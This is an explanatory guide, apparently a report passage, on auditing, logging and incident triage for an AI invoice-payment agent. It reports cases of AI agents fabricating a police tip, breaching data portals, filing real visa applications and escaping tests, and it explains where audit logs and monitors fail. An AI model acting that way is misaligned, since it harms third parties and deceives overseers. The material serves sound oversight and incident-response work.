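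Scripts cause a different gap in the logs. Theodoro gave an agent a tool for running scripts, which could perform many operations in one call, and the agent used it for 86% of its 1,283 actions. The logs held one entry per script. An invoice agent with such a tool could schedule 40 payments and leave a single log entry, so the payment software should log each payment separately.

*Auditable Agents* suggests two measures for reporting the results: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. If 78,400 of the 80,000 actions have entries, the first is 98%. A payment entry with eight of its nine required fields scores 89% on the second, but that isn't acceptable if the missing field is the account number.

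### Actions that no log recorded

Reading an invoice changes nothing in the purchasing system or at the bank, so neither can be used to find a read missing from the agent's trace. Such a read still matters if someone suspects that the agent leaked a supplier's prices. The company can estimate how many reads are missing from two incomplete logs with the formula that Potts and colleagues applied to hospital risks. Suppose the agent's trace contains 19,400 reads, the document store's log contains 19,600, and 19,100 appear in both. Together the logs contain 19,900 different reads. The formula estimates a total of about 19,908, so about eight reads are in neither log.

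That estimate assumes that the logs lose entries independently. Theodoro tested what happens when they don't, by replaying recorded agent sessions and deliberately shutting down the two programs that forwarded log data. Both stopped for 15 to 45 seconds in runs of about two minutes. On average, one log missed 19% of actions, the other missed 30%, and 6.8% of actions appeared in no record. Without an outage, nothing was missing.

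When the estimate used the two logs alone, its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs, and it fell short by an average of 54 actions out of roughly 330. Both logs had failed at the same moments, so their overlap was a poor guide to how many actions both had missed. When Theodoro added a record of the final state, which did not depend on either forwarding program, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical problems, and if they count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, or about 90%.

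A simpler safeguard is for the document store to number every request, so that a gap reveals a lost entry. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the documents. When 5% of actions bypassed such a counter in Theodoro's simulations, intervals based on it almost never contained the true number.

### Rebuilding cases against the clock

The company next gives a list of invoice numbers to an internal auditor who had no part in running the agent. For each invoice, the auditor has an hour to answer the five questions and must name the record behind every answer. Some of the invoices should come from sandbox runs in which testers planted F1 to F4, so that the testers know the right answers. Even if the auditor reconstructs all 20 out of 20 cases correctly, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%. If the auditor can't reconstruct some cases, the first few failures will usually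 show what to repair.

Naming the record matters because people and models can reach the right answer on weak evidence. In the study by Dai and colleagues, three AI readers correctly identified, in 74% to 91% of runs, what a programming agent had set out to fix. But they overestimated the share of their evidence that came from anything besides the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

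The question "On what information?" is likely to take the longest to answer. The agent's input may include an email, a scan, a purchase order, the company's prompt and instructions added by the model's vendor. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty in benchmark tests, where the context is spread over several systems and nobody can easily reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. The purchase order may have changed since the match, so the auditor needs the version from that moment. The systems' clocks also need to agree. If the payment software's clock runs two minutes fast, a clerk's telephone call made just after a payment could appear to come before it.

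Some audits concern a claim about many actions instead of a single case. For these, Zhao recommends settling four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. Suppose the company claims that a clerk telephoned the supplier before every change of bank details took effect in November. The auditor could compare the change history with the telephone provider's list of calls, and reach one of three verdicts:

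- Contradicted: at least one change has no earlier call, and the list of calls is complete.
- Supported: the change history is complete, and every change has an earlier call.
- Undecidable: a necessary record is missing, and the auditor names it.

One exception is enough to contradict the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the history includes every change. If the provider lost its list of calls for one afternoon, an auditor can't determine whether the changes made that day complied, and shouldn't count them as violations, because the calls may well have taken place. The list also can't show what the clerk asked or whether the person who answered was the supplier.

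Shared logins can also make a case undecidable. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account while the agent's log shows three. People can use the account too, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth. This is another reason to give the invoice agent its own login.

### Altering the log on purpose

Many audit logs rely on a hash chain to reveal tampering. Each entry's fingerprint covers its own content and the previous fingerprint:

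fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1),

where H is the hash function. If somebody changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer fits, and neither does any later one. To prevent a forger from simply recalculating the chain, the logging program can add a secret key to the calculation or regularly send the newest fingerprint to an outside party. Dai and colleagues had a public service timestamp theirs. A related structure, the Merkle tree, combines fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. With it, an auditor can confirm that an entry belongs to a log of 80,000 by checking about 17 fingerprints.

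*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain with a secret key in 500 trials on logs of ten entries. The attacks changed a field, deleted a middle entry, swapped two entries, or forged a fingerprint in one of two ways, and the check detected every one. None of the attacks removed the newest entries, which leaves a shorter chain that still fits together. The invoice company should include that in its own test, on a copy of the log:

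| Change to the log | Chain with a secret key | Newest fingerprint held by an outside party | Comparison with the systems of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an old entry | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it if the field appears in both |
| Delete a middle entry | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Delete the newest entries | Misses it | Detects it for entries up to the last fingerprint sent | Detects it |
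| Rebuild the chain with the stolen key | Misses it | Detects it for entries up to the last fingerprint sent | Detects missing or invented actions |
| Never log an action | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Log an action that never happened | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |

The last two rows show the main limit of tamper-evident logs. Dai and colleagues gave a harness its own hash chain and made it write false records in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain passed its check every time because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them. A log that a vendor accurately describes as "tamper-proof" may therefore still be incomplete.

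The comparison can also miss errors in the data the agent receives. If the scanning program misreads an invoice before the agent sees it (one way that F3 can arise), the log, the purchasing system and the payment software may all contain the same wrong amount, and an auditor can find the error only by checking the original scan.

### Switching the log off

In the last part of the test, engineers make the logging program fail in the sandbox by stopping it, filling its disk or removing its write permission. They then check whether an alert reaches a person, whether payments stop, and whether the log marks the gap once logging resumes.

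*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) explains that several published designs let the agent continue when logging fails, or save the record only after the action. The records are then hardest to keep complete when the system is under stress, which is when an investigator is most likely to need them. Under the opposite rule, the software blocks each action until it has safely stored the record. The invoice company could apply this rule to payments and bank details, where a ten-minute delay does no harm because due dates are days away. It might let the agent keep reading invoices even when logging fails.

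A record written before the action can't contain the result, so each payment needs two entries, one for the attempt and one for the outcome. If the outcome entry is missing, the clerk knows that a payment may or may not exist, the situation that leads to F2.

### What happened and why

A complete record of F4 would show which documents the agent had read and that it reported a match when the purchasing system had none, but not why the model reported one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. These logs can suggest where to investigate, but the company should not treat them as proof of why the agent acted as it did, because they may omit factors that influenced it.

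Experiments give better evidence of a cause. Suppose the agent changed a supplier's account number after reading an email and a scanned letter. Engineers can rebuild the input in the sandbox and run the agent 20 times with the letter and 20 times without it. If the agent changes the number in 18 of the runs with the letter and none of the runs without it, the letter was very probably the cause. Engineers can do this only if the company kept the exact input and can still use the same model version, so it helps to investigate before the vendor retires that version.

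The company can make many decisions from the record of actions alone, without knowing the cause. For example, it can return money, reopen an order and tell a supplier what happened.

### OpenTelemetry and Part 11

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what programs do, and it comes with free software. It divides a trace into spans, each of which records the start, end and labels of one operation. Its conventions for generative AI give the labels common names, so that tools from different vendors can read the same trace. The labels cover the kind of operation, the tool, an identifier for each tool call, and the amount of text processed. Separate labels record the model that the program requested and the model that produced the response, which would reveal a vendor redirecting requests to a newer version.

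The conventions suit debugging better than auditing. The 2025 version made it optional to record prompts and the values sent to tools, because these may contain sensitive data. A trace with default settings could therefore show that the agent called the payment tool but not whom it paid. The company would have to turn on those fields and add its own labels for the authority behind each action. Records can also be lost. In Theodoro's stress test, the log that missed 19% of actions consisted of OpenTelemetry spans with default settings, which the software discarded when the forwarding program stayed down too long.

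The US regulation 21 CFR Part 11 has set rules for drug and device makers' electronic records since 1997. It applies to records that FDA rules require, and calls for secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of every entry that an operator creates, changes or deletes. A change must leave the earlier information readable. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself and let the FDA inspect and copy it. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. Each electronic signature must belong to only one person.

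Part 11 does not apply to the invoice company, but the company could adopt much of it. A supplier's record would then show the old account number beside the new one, and the agent could not sign as a clerk. But the regulation predates language models, and an audit trail that satisfied it could still omit the model version and the documents on which a decision was based.

### The EU's logging duties

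*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale and in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

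*Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

The postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 became law when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Both logging duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

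Neither duty covers an agent that only pays suppliers. Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a company that does have a high-risk system could keep every log the Act requires and still be unable to answer an auditor's question. Detailed logging standards were still in draft in September 2026.

### Privacy, storage and retention

An audit trail that answers all five questions contains a lot of personal data. Some of the invoice company's suppliers are individuals, and their invoices show home addresses and bank details. The GDPR, the European data protection law, requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The six-month minimum gives companies a baseline for their deletion schedules, according to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, but it doesn't entitle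 them to keep everything forever.

Deleting a log entry breaks the hash chain. The company can avoid this by keeping personal data out of the chain. The log holds the invoice's fingerprint, and the company keeps the invoice in a separate store with its own deletion date, so the chain stays intact when the invoice is deleted.

Anyone with the log could recover short data, such as an eight-digit account number, from its fingerprint. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit numbers, and a computer can calculate all their fingerprints in well under a minute. To prevent this, the company should add a long random value to the data before calculating the fingerprint, store that value with the original data, and delete both together. Zhao also recommends limiting the second record to the fields that the auditor's decision rule needs, and restricting who can read it.

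Storage is a smaller problem for this company. If a trace takes 200 kilobytes per invoice, a month's traces take 4 gigabytes. The outside record that Dai and colleagues kept needed at least 1.08 times the space of the harness's own records, and 2.78 times as they stored it, with every rewrite of a file saved. At the higher figure, the traces and the outside record would together take about 15 gigabytes a month, or 1,270 gigabytes after seven years. Storing those seven years of records would cost about $25 a month, assuming a price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. An agent that works through a screen and saves an image at every step would need far more space.

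The retention period should depend on how long a failure can go unnoticed. A supplier may notice a missing payment within weeks, but small overpayments might not be found until the annual accounts. The company could keep full traces for 18 months, to cover a financial year and its audit, and keep the shorter payment records for as long as tax law requires. It should also suspend deletion of records for any disputed invoice, because a routine deletion during an investigation would destroy the evidence and could look deliberate.

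## Sorting failures in operation and learning from them

Once the invoice agent is live, possible failures appear every day. The payment software rejects a payment, a clerk's audit finds a wrong amount, or a supplier calls about missing money. Somebody has to decide which of these need a person's attention today, which can wait, and which call for a change to the worksheet.

Johnson reports that the president of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, told Congress in October 2026 that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, because researchers have too much data to sift. The invoice company has less data, but still too much for people to read in full, so it needs rules that separate the few urgent findings from the rest.

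### An experiment in sorting by severity

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tried out such rules on an AI workflow for auditors that checked company files for unrecorded debts. They generated files for 120 fictional manufacturers, each with ten documents such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. They ran the workflow on all 120 clean sets of files, and again on 100 of those sets with a planted error, such as a wrong total or a mismatched supplier name, for a total of 220 runs.

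They adapted the four levels of MIL-STD-882E so that each one determines a response:

| Level | What the failure does | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Halt automated processing and escalate immediately |
| L2, critical | Produces materially wrong results or misses something significant | A person reviews it before anybody relies on the result |
| L3, marginal | Produces worse but usable results | People check samples from time to time |
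| L4, negligible | Has little effect | Software handles it, or it waits |

Eight monitoring programs then searched the records of each run. Some applied fixed rules. The others looked for unusual values using a z-score:

z = (value − average) / standard deviation.

Most of these flagged anything at least two standard deviations from the average in the wrong direction. To compare one run with the rest, the researchers left it out of the average, so that an extreme run could not hide its own deviation. The monitors produced 10,453 findings:

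| What the monitor found | Findings | Level | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted values with no basis in the document | 10,057 | L3 | Automatic tracking |
| Other outliers among the documents of one run | 79 | L3 | Automatic tracking |
| Runs that spent unusual amounts of time on one stage | 74 | L3 | Automatic tracking |
| Runs with unusually incomplete extraction | 23 | L2 | A person |
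| Documents listed but never processed | 220 | L2 | A person |

People therefore had to look at 243 findings, or about one in 43. But the 220 findings in the last row concerned documents that did not exist. The simulator had counted hidden files that Mac computers create, so it listed 20 documents for each run when there were only ten. Boston and colleagues explain this in a footnote and point out that without these findings, people would have had to check only 23 out of 10,233. Still, nine-tenths of the findings the rules sent to people were false leads. Some of the remaining 23 may have been due to chance. If the values followed a bell curve, about five of the 220 runs would have crossed the two-standard-deviation line with nothing wrong.

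The rules also missed the workflow's most obvious real defect. The workflow read every document as an invoice, even bank statements, which caused the 10,057 findings in the first row. Each was rated L3, so the rules assigned none of them to a person. Anyone who looked at the total would have noticed a problem, which is a reason to rate the defect once, as a whole. That rating should be higher than marginal, because the workflow misread most of its documents.

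The monitors also couldn't tell the files with planted errors from the clean ones. Boston and colleagues had expected the variation in the findings to reveal the errors, but report that it didn't. They attribute this to defects that affected every document in the same way and hid everything else. They expect defects that occur only on some inputs, such as very long documents, to hide only some errors. This seems right, but it means the experiment can't show whether the findings sent to people were more serious than those left to software.

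Another limitation is that the routing used only severity, though the full method also considers probability and exposure (how widely the failure spreads). The researchers had fixed each monitor's severity in advance, so in effect they had decided that people would read the output of two of the eight monitors. No finding was rated L1 or L4.

Boston and colleagues also suggest using variation to distinguish kinds of defect. The number of baseless values was nearly the same in every run, with a standard deviation of 2% of the average, which points to a fixed fault. Comparisons between runs produced an average of 0.44 findings per run, with a standard deviation of 125% of the average, which they interpret as intermittent trouble. The first inference is useful, but the second is weaker because independent events averaging 0.44 per run would have a standard deviation of about 1/√0.44, or 150%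 of the average, by chance alone.

The experiment shows that a few fixed rules can reduce a very large set of findings to one that people can read. It is still unclear whether the rules pick the right findings, and the evidence comes from one faulty workflow on synthetic files. Four of the five researchers work for a vendor, Reins AI. The researchers recommend starting to monitor early because gross defects show up first. They also propose that error detection becomes possible once engineers have repaired those defects, but they have not yet followed a system through the repair.

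### Routing the invoice agent's findings

The invoice company can use similar levels, but it should assign them based on what happened, not which program noticed it. A program can match each finding to a row of the worksheet and start from that row's severity. If no row fits, the finding should count as critical until somebody rates it, because it may be a failure nobody has thought of.

Here is an invented routing table:

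| Severity | Who looks at it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The finance director and the owner of the worksheet row | Immediately, with the agent stopped |
| Critical | The owner of the row | The same day, and before any affected payment leaves |
| Marginal | The owner of the row, with similar findings grouped together | Within a week |
| Negligible | A program counts them, and a clerk reads 20 at random | Every month |

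Severity does not show how much time is left to act. If two critical findings arrive on the same morning and one concerns a payment due that afternoon, the owner should start with that one, even if the other is larger, because the money may not be recoverable the next day.

Grouping prevents the mistake with the misread audit files. If one rounding error causes the agent to overpay 300 invoices by $20 each, each overpayment is negligible, but the $6,000 total is marginal on the company's scale. The program should therefore add up findings with the same apparent cause and rate the total.

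The clerk uses the random sample to check the program's sorting. If a tenth of the findings the program rated negligible should have been rated higher, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2% should have been rated higher, the chance is 33%, so the clerk will need several months to notice.

### Control incidents and near misses

Companies need common definitions to compare their failures with those of others. In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A control incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organization.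 A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of a near miss, which is an event that could easily have done harm but didn't. The agencies classify events by whether the agent broke through its limits. If it did, the event is a control incident even if it caused no harm. An agent that nearly bankrupts a supplier while staying within its limits has caused neither a control incident nor a near miss in the agencies' sense.

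Few of the worksheet's failures fit these definitions. F1, the changed bank details, starts with an attacker, and the agencies treat actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed. They give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident, but F2, the double payment, usually comes from an ordinary retry. F3, the misread amount, is simply an error. F4, the match reported but never made, might qualify if the agent reported it to get past a block. The company can use the agencies' terms when it reports to outsiders, but it needs a broader list for its own use.

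The agencies also ask organisations to set up severity scoring for control incidents and near misses. They mention two factors, the agent's actions and the degree of impact on internal or external systems, but give no levels or thresholds. They list "Incident Severity Scores" under areas for future work. For now each organisation has to write its own scale, so one company may rate an incident "critical" that another would rate "marginal".

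There are other gaps besides severity. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities, and later published the results as Internal Report 8621. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the main areas for future work include monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. NIST also plans to update its general guideline on responding to cyber incidents, last revised in April 2025.

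Responsibility is probably the most awkward of these gaps for the invoice company. If a new model version starts reporting false matches, the vendor can examine only the model and the company only the purchasing system. They should agree in the contract on who investigates, how quickly the vendor answers, and which records each side supplies. Many companies have probably not done this. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, a lawyer's opinion piece, says that many organisations have well-tested plans for cyber attacks but few have updated them for AI incidents.

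### Two incidents, each rated twice

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the company said the instructions "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

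The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny, and said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact".

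In the second incident, in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The company and the police, like the prime minister in a single statement, were judging different things. Actual severity is the harm an event did. Potential severity is the worst credible harm it could have done. Using the invoice company's levels as far as they fit, the ratings might be:

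| | Actual severity | Potential severity | What decides the potential rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip in Philadelphia | Negligible: no detective acted on it | Critical: detectives follow a false lead and question an innocent person | How seriously the police take anonymous tips |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | Negligible or marginal, if the direct effects were minor | Catastrophic if the agent could have exposed many patients' records, lower if it could not | Which data the agent could reach, and whether it could change or send them |

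Both incidents look minor if rated by actual severity alone, but in Philadelphia only a spam filter stopped the false tip. Nobody had installed the filter to stop AI agents, so the next false tip might get through. MIT's harm scale, which counts only reported harm, would rate the false tip the same as a typing error.

Ratings of potential severity need a limit, because with enough imagination any event could have been a disaster. As in the worksheet, the rater may remove the lucky circumstance, here the spam filter, but may not add a series of unlikely ones, such as a wrongful conviction based on one anonymous message. For the Medicare breach, the rater first needs to know what the agent's access would have allowed. Until someone has established this, the higher rating should stand.

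The company can record both ratings, using actual severity to determine whom it must compensate and potential severity to determine who investigates and how soon. If it used only actual severity, it would give little attention to events that caused no harm, even though it can learn from them before a similar event does cause harm.

A harmless event may also repeat. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's tests, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model used the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. The department processed none of them. Investigating the first application when it was filed might have prevented the other 19.

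### Deadlines for reporting

The EU AI Act sets deadlines for telling the authorities. Article 73 covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report it as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than:

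| Incident | Latest report after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that doesn't have all the facts in time can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before making any change to the system that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities.

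Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will not apply to the invoice agent. For high-risk systems, it should take effect in practice on the same postponed dates as the logging duties, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The Philadelphia case shows that a reporting deadline can do little about slow detection. Anthropic found the tip after 72 days, and the call to the police came nine days later. Anthropic would therefore have met a 15-day limit that started when it became aware of the tip. The invoice company should measure both the time from an event to its discovery and the time from discovery to the first report, and set a target for each. It also needs a way for outsiders to report problems, which the US agencies recommend. For example, a supplier who calls the switchboard about a missing payment should reach a clerk who can stop the agent.

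Reporting rules that apply only after actual harm also miss potential harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* discusses a breach of Hugging Face, another AI company, by OpenAI agents. Californian officials said the incident did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

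US federal practice is still taking shape. After the visa applications became public, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing the process, Hoefer reports. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that at the end of November companies were still deciding how, when and what to report. Most of this concerns the developers of the most advanced models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that independent reporting should extend beyond those models, partly because many agents already support finance and business operations. The invoice agent is one of these, and a wrong payment would probably never appear in a public report.

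### Aviation's near-miss reports

Reporting can serve learning as well as enforcement. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes formally notifying an authority from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. The best-known example of such an exchange is in aviation.

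In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Partly in response, the US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff voluntarily report errors and close calls. NASA runs the reporting system for the FAA, so the regulator that could punish a pilot never sees who wrote the report. NASA removes identifying details before publishing reports. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

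A company can copy most of this on a small scale. Clerks could report their own mistakes, such as approving a new bank account without calling, to an internal auditor who removes the names before the finance director reads the reports. Companies with similar agents would benefit even more from pooling these reports, since a forgery that fools one company's agent will probably be sent to the others. Companies may hesitate because a report can reveal a weakness to attackers or annoy a customer, but a neutral body like NASA would help with both worries.

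The way pilots report near misses only partly carries over to AI agents. A pilot usually knows about a close call, but an agent that reports a match it never made gives no sign that anything is wrong. Reports of agents' near misses therefore have to come mostly from the systems around them, such as the payment software's list of refused payments. As with public incident databases, a rise in reports may only mean that people have become more willing to report, and the company should welcome that willingness.

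### One double payment and what it changes

This invented example shows how a near miss can lead the company to change its documents. On 16 November, the company installs version 3.3 of the payment tool, through which the agent sends its instructions. The new version adds the date to each payment's reference. Just before midnight on 1 December, the agent schedules a $2,500 payment and receives no confirmation. It tries again 30 seconds later, after midnight. The new date changes the reference, so the payment software accepts a second payment. In the morning a clerk notices both on the list of pending payments and cancels one.

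The actual severity is negligible, because no money was paid out. To rate the potential severity, the treasurer, who owns the row for F2, assumes that the clerk missed the pair and that the payment software stalled at midnight while the agent was working through a batch of 40 invoices. That would cost $100,000, which rates as marginal, the same as the existing rating.

Next, the treasurer looks for earlier cases. Anthropic did the same after its models had reached outside systems during security tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it searched its past transcripts and built a program that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a search can miss incidents if it doesn't cover every transcript. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but had missed a separate batch.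 It came across that batch, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR.

The treasurer therefore searches the payment software, instead of the agent's log, for any invoice number with two payments since 16 November. One other invoice has two payments, also $2,500 each, and both have gone out. The company asks the supplier to return the second payment.

The two pairs lead to these changes:

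| Document | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worksheet, cause of F2 | The confirmation never arrived | Adds: the reference changed between attempts |
| Worksheet, control | The software refuses a repeated reference | The software also refuses a second payment for the same invoice number |
| Validation check | Testers delay confirmations during the day | Adds delays across midnight, the end of the month and a restart |
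| Test of the block | Testers send two payments with the same reference | Testers also make the tool retry, and confirm that the reference stays the same |
| Stop rule | Five pairs of equal payments to a supplier on one day | Counts pairs within three days, and stops new payments if one invoice number is paid twice |
| List of changes that require a retest | New payment software, new tool | Adds: a new version of any existing tool |

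The last row corrects the mistake that allowed the fault. The company's list covered new tools and new payment software, but nobody had considered an update to the program between the agent and that software. The old test of the block could not have found the fault either, because testers checked that the software refused a repeated reference by typing the reference themselves, so they never saw the tool produce a different one.

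A dozen new scripted cases are enough, because the fault is in ordinary software, which builds the reference the same way every time. The company doesn't need another 299 invoices with a midnight delay. It still reruns the full F2 check, because the agent may respond differently to the new tool.

The event also affects the ranking for a short time. One double payment got through in 16 nights, a rate of about 23 a year, or $57,000. Adding this to the earlier estimate of $100,000 a year for F2 gives $157,000, almost exactly the estimate for F4. A rate based on one payment is little better than a guess, though, since the true figure could be anywhere from less than one a year to about 127. The treasurer doesn't need to know the true rate, because the repair takes an afternoon and is worth doing first in any case. F2 can return to its old place in the ranking once the repair has passed its tests.

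In the last of these tests, engineers leave the faulty version 3.3 in the sandbox, turn on the new block and delay a confirmation past midnight. The tool should again send a changed reference, but this time the payment software should reject the second payment.
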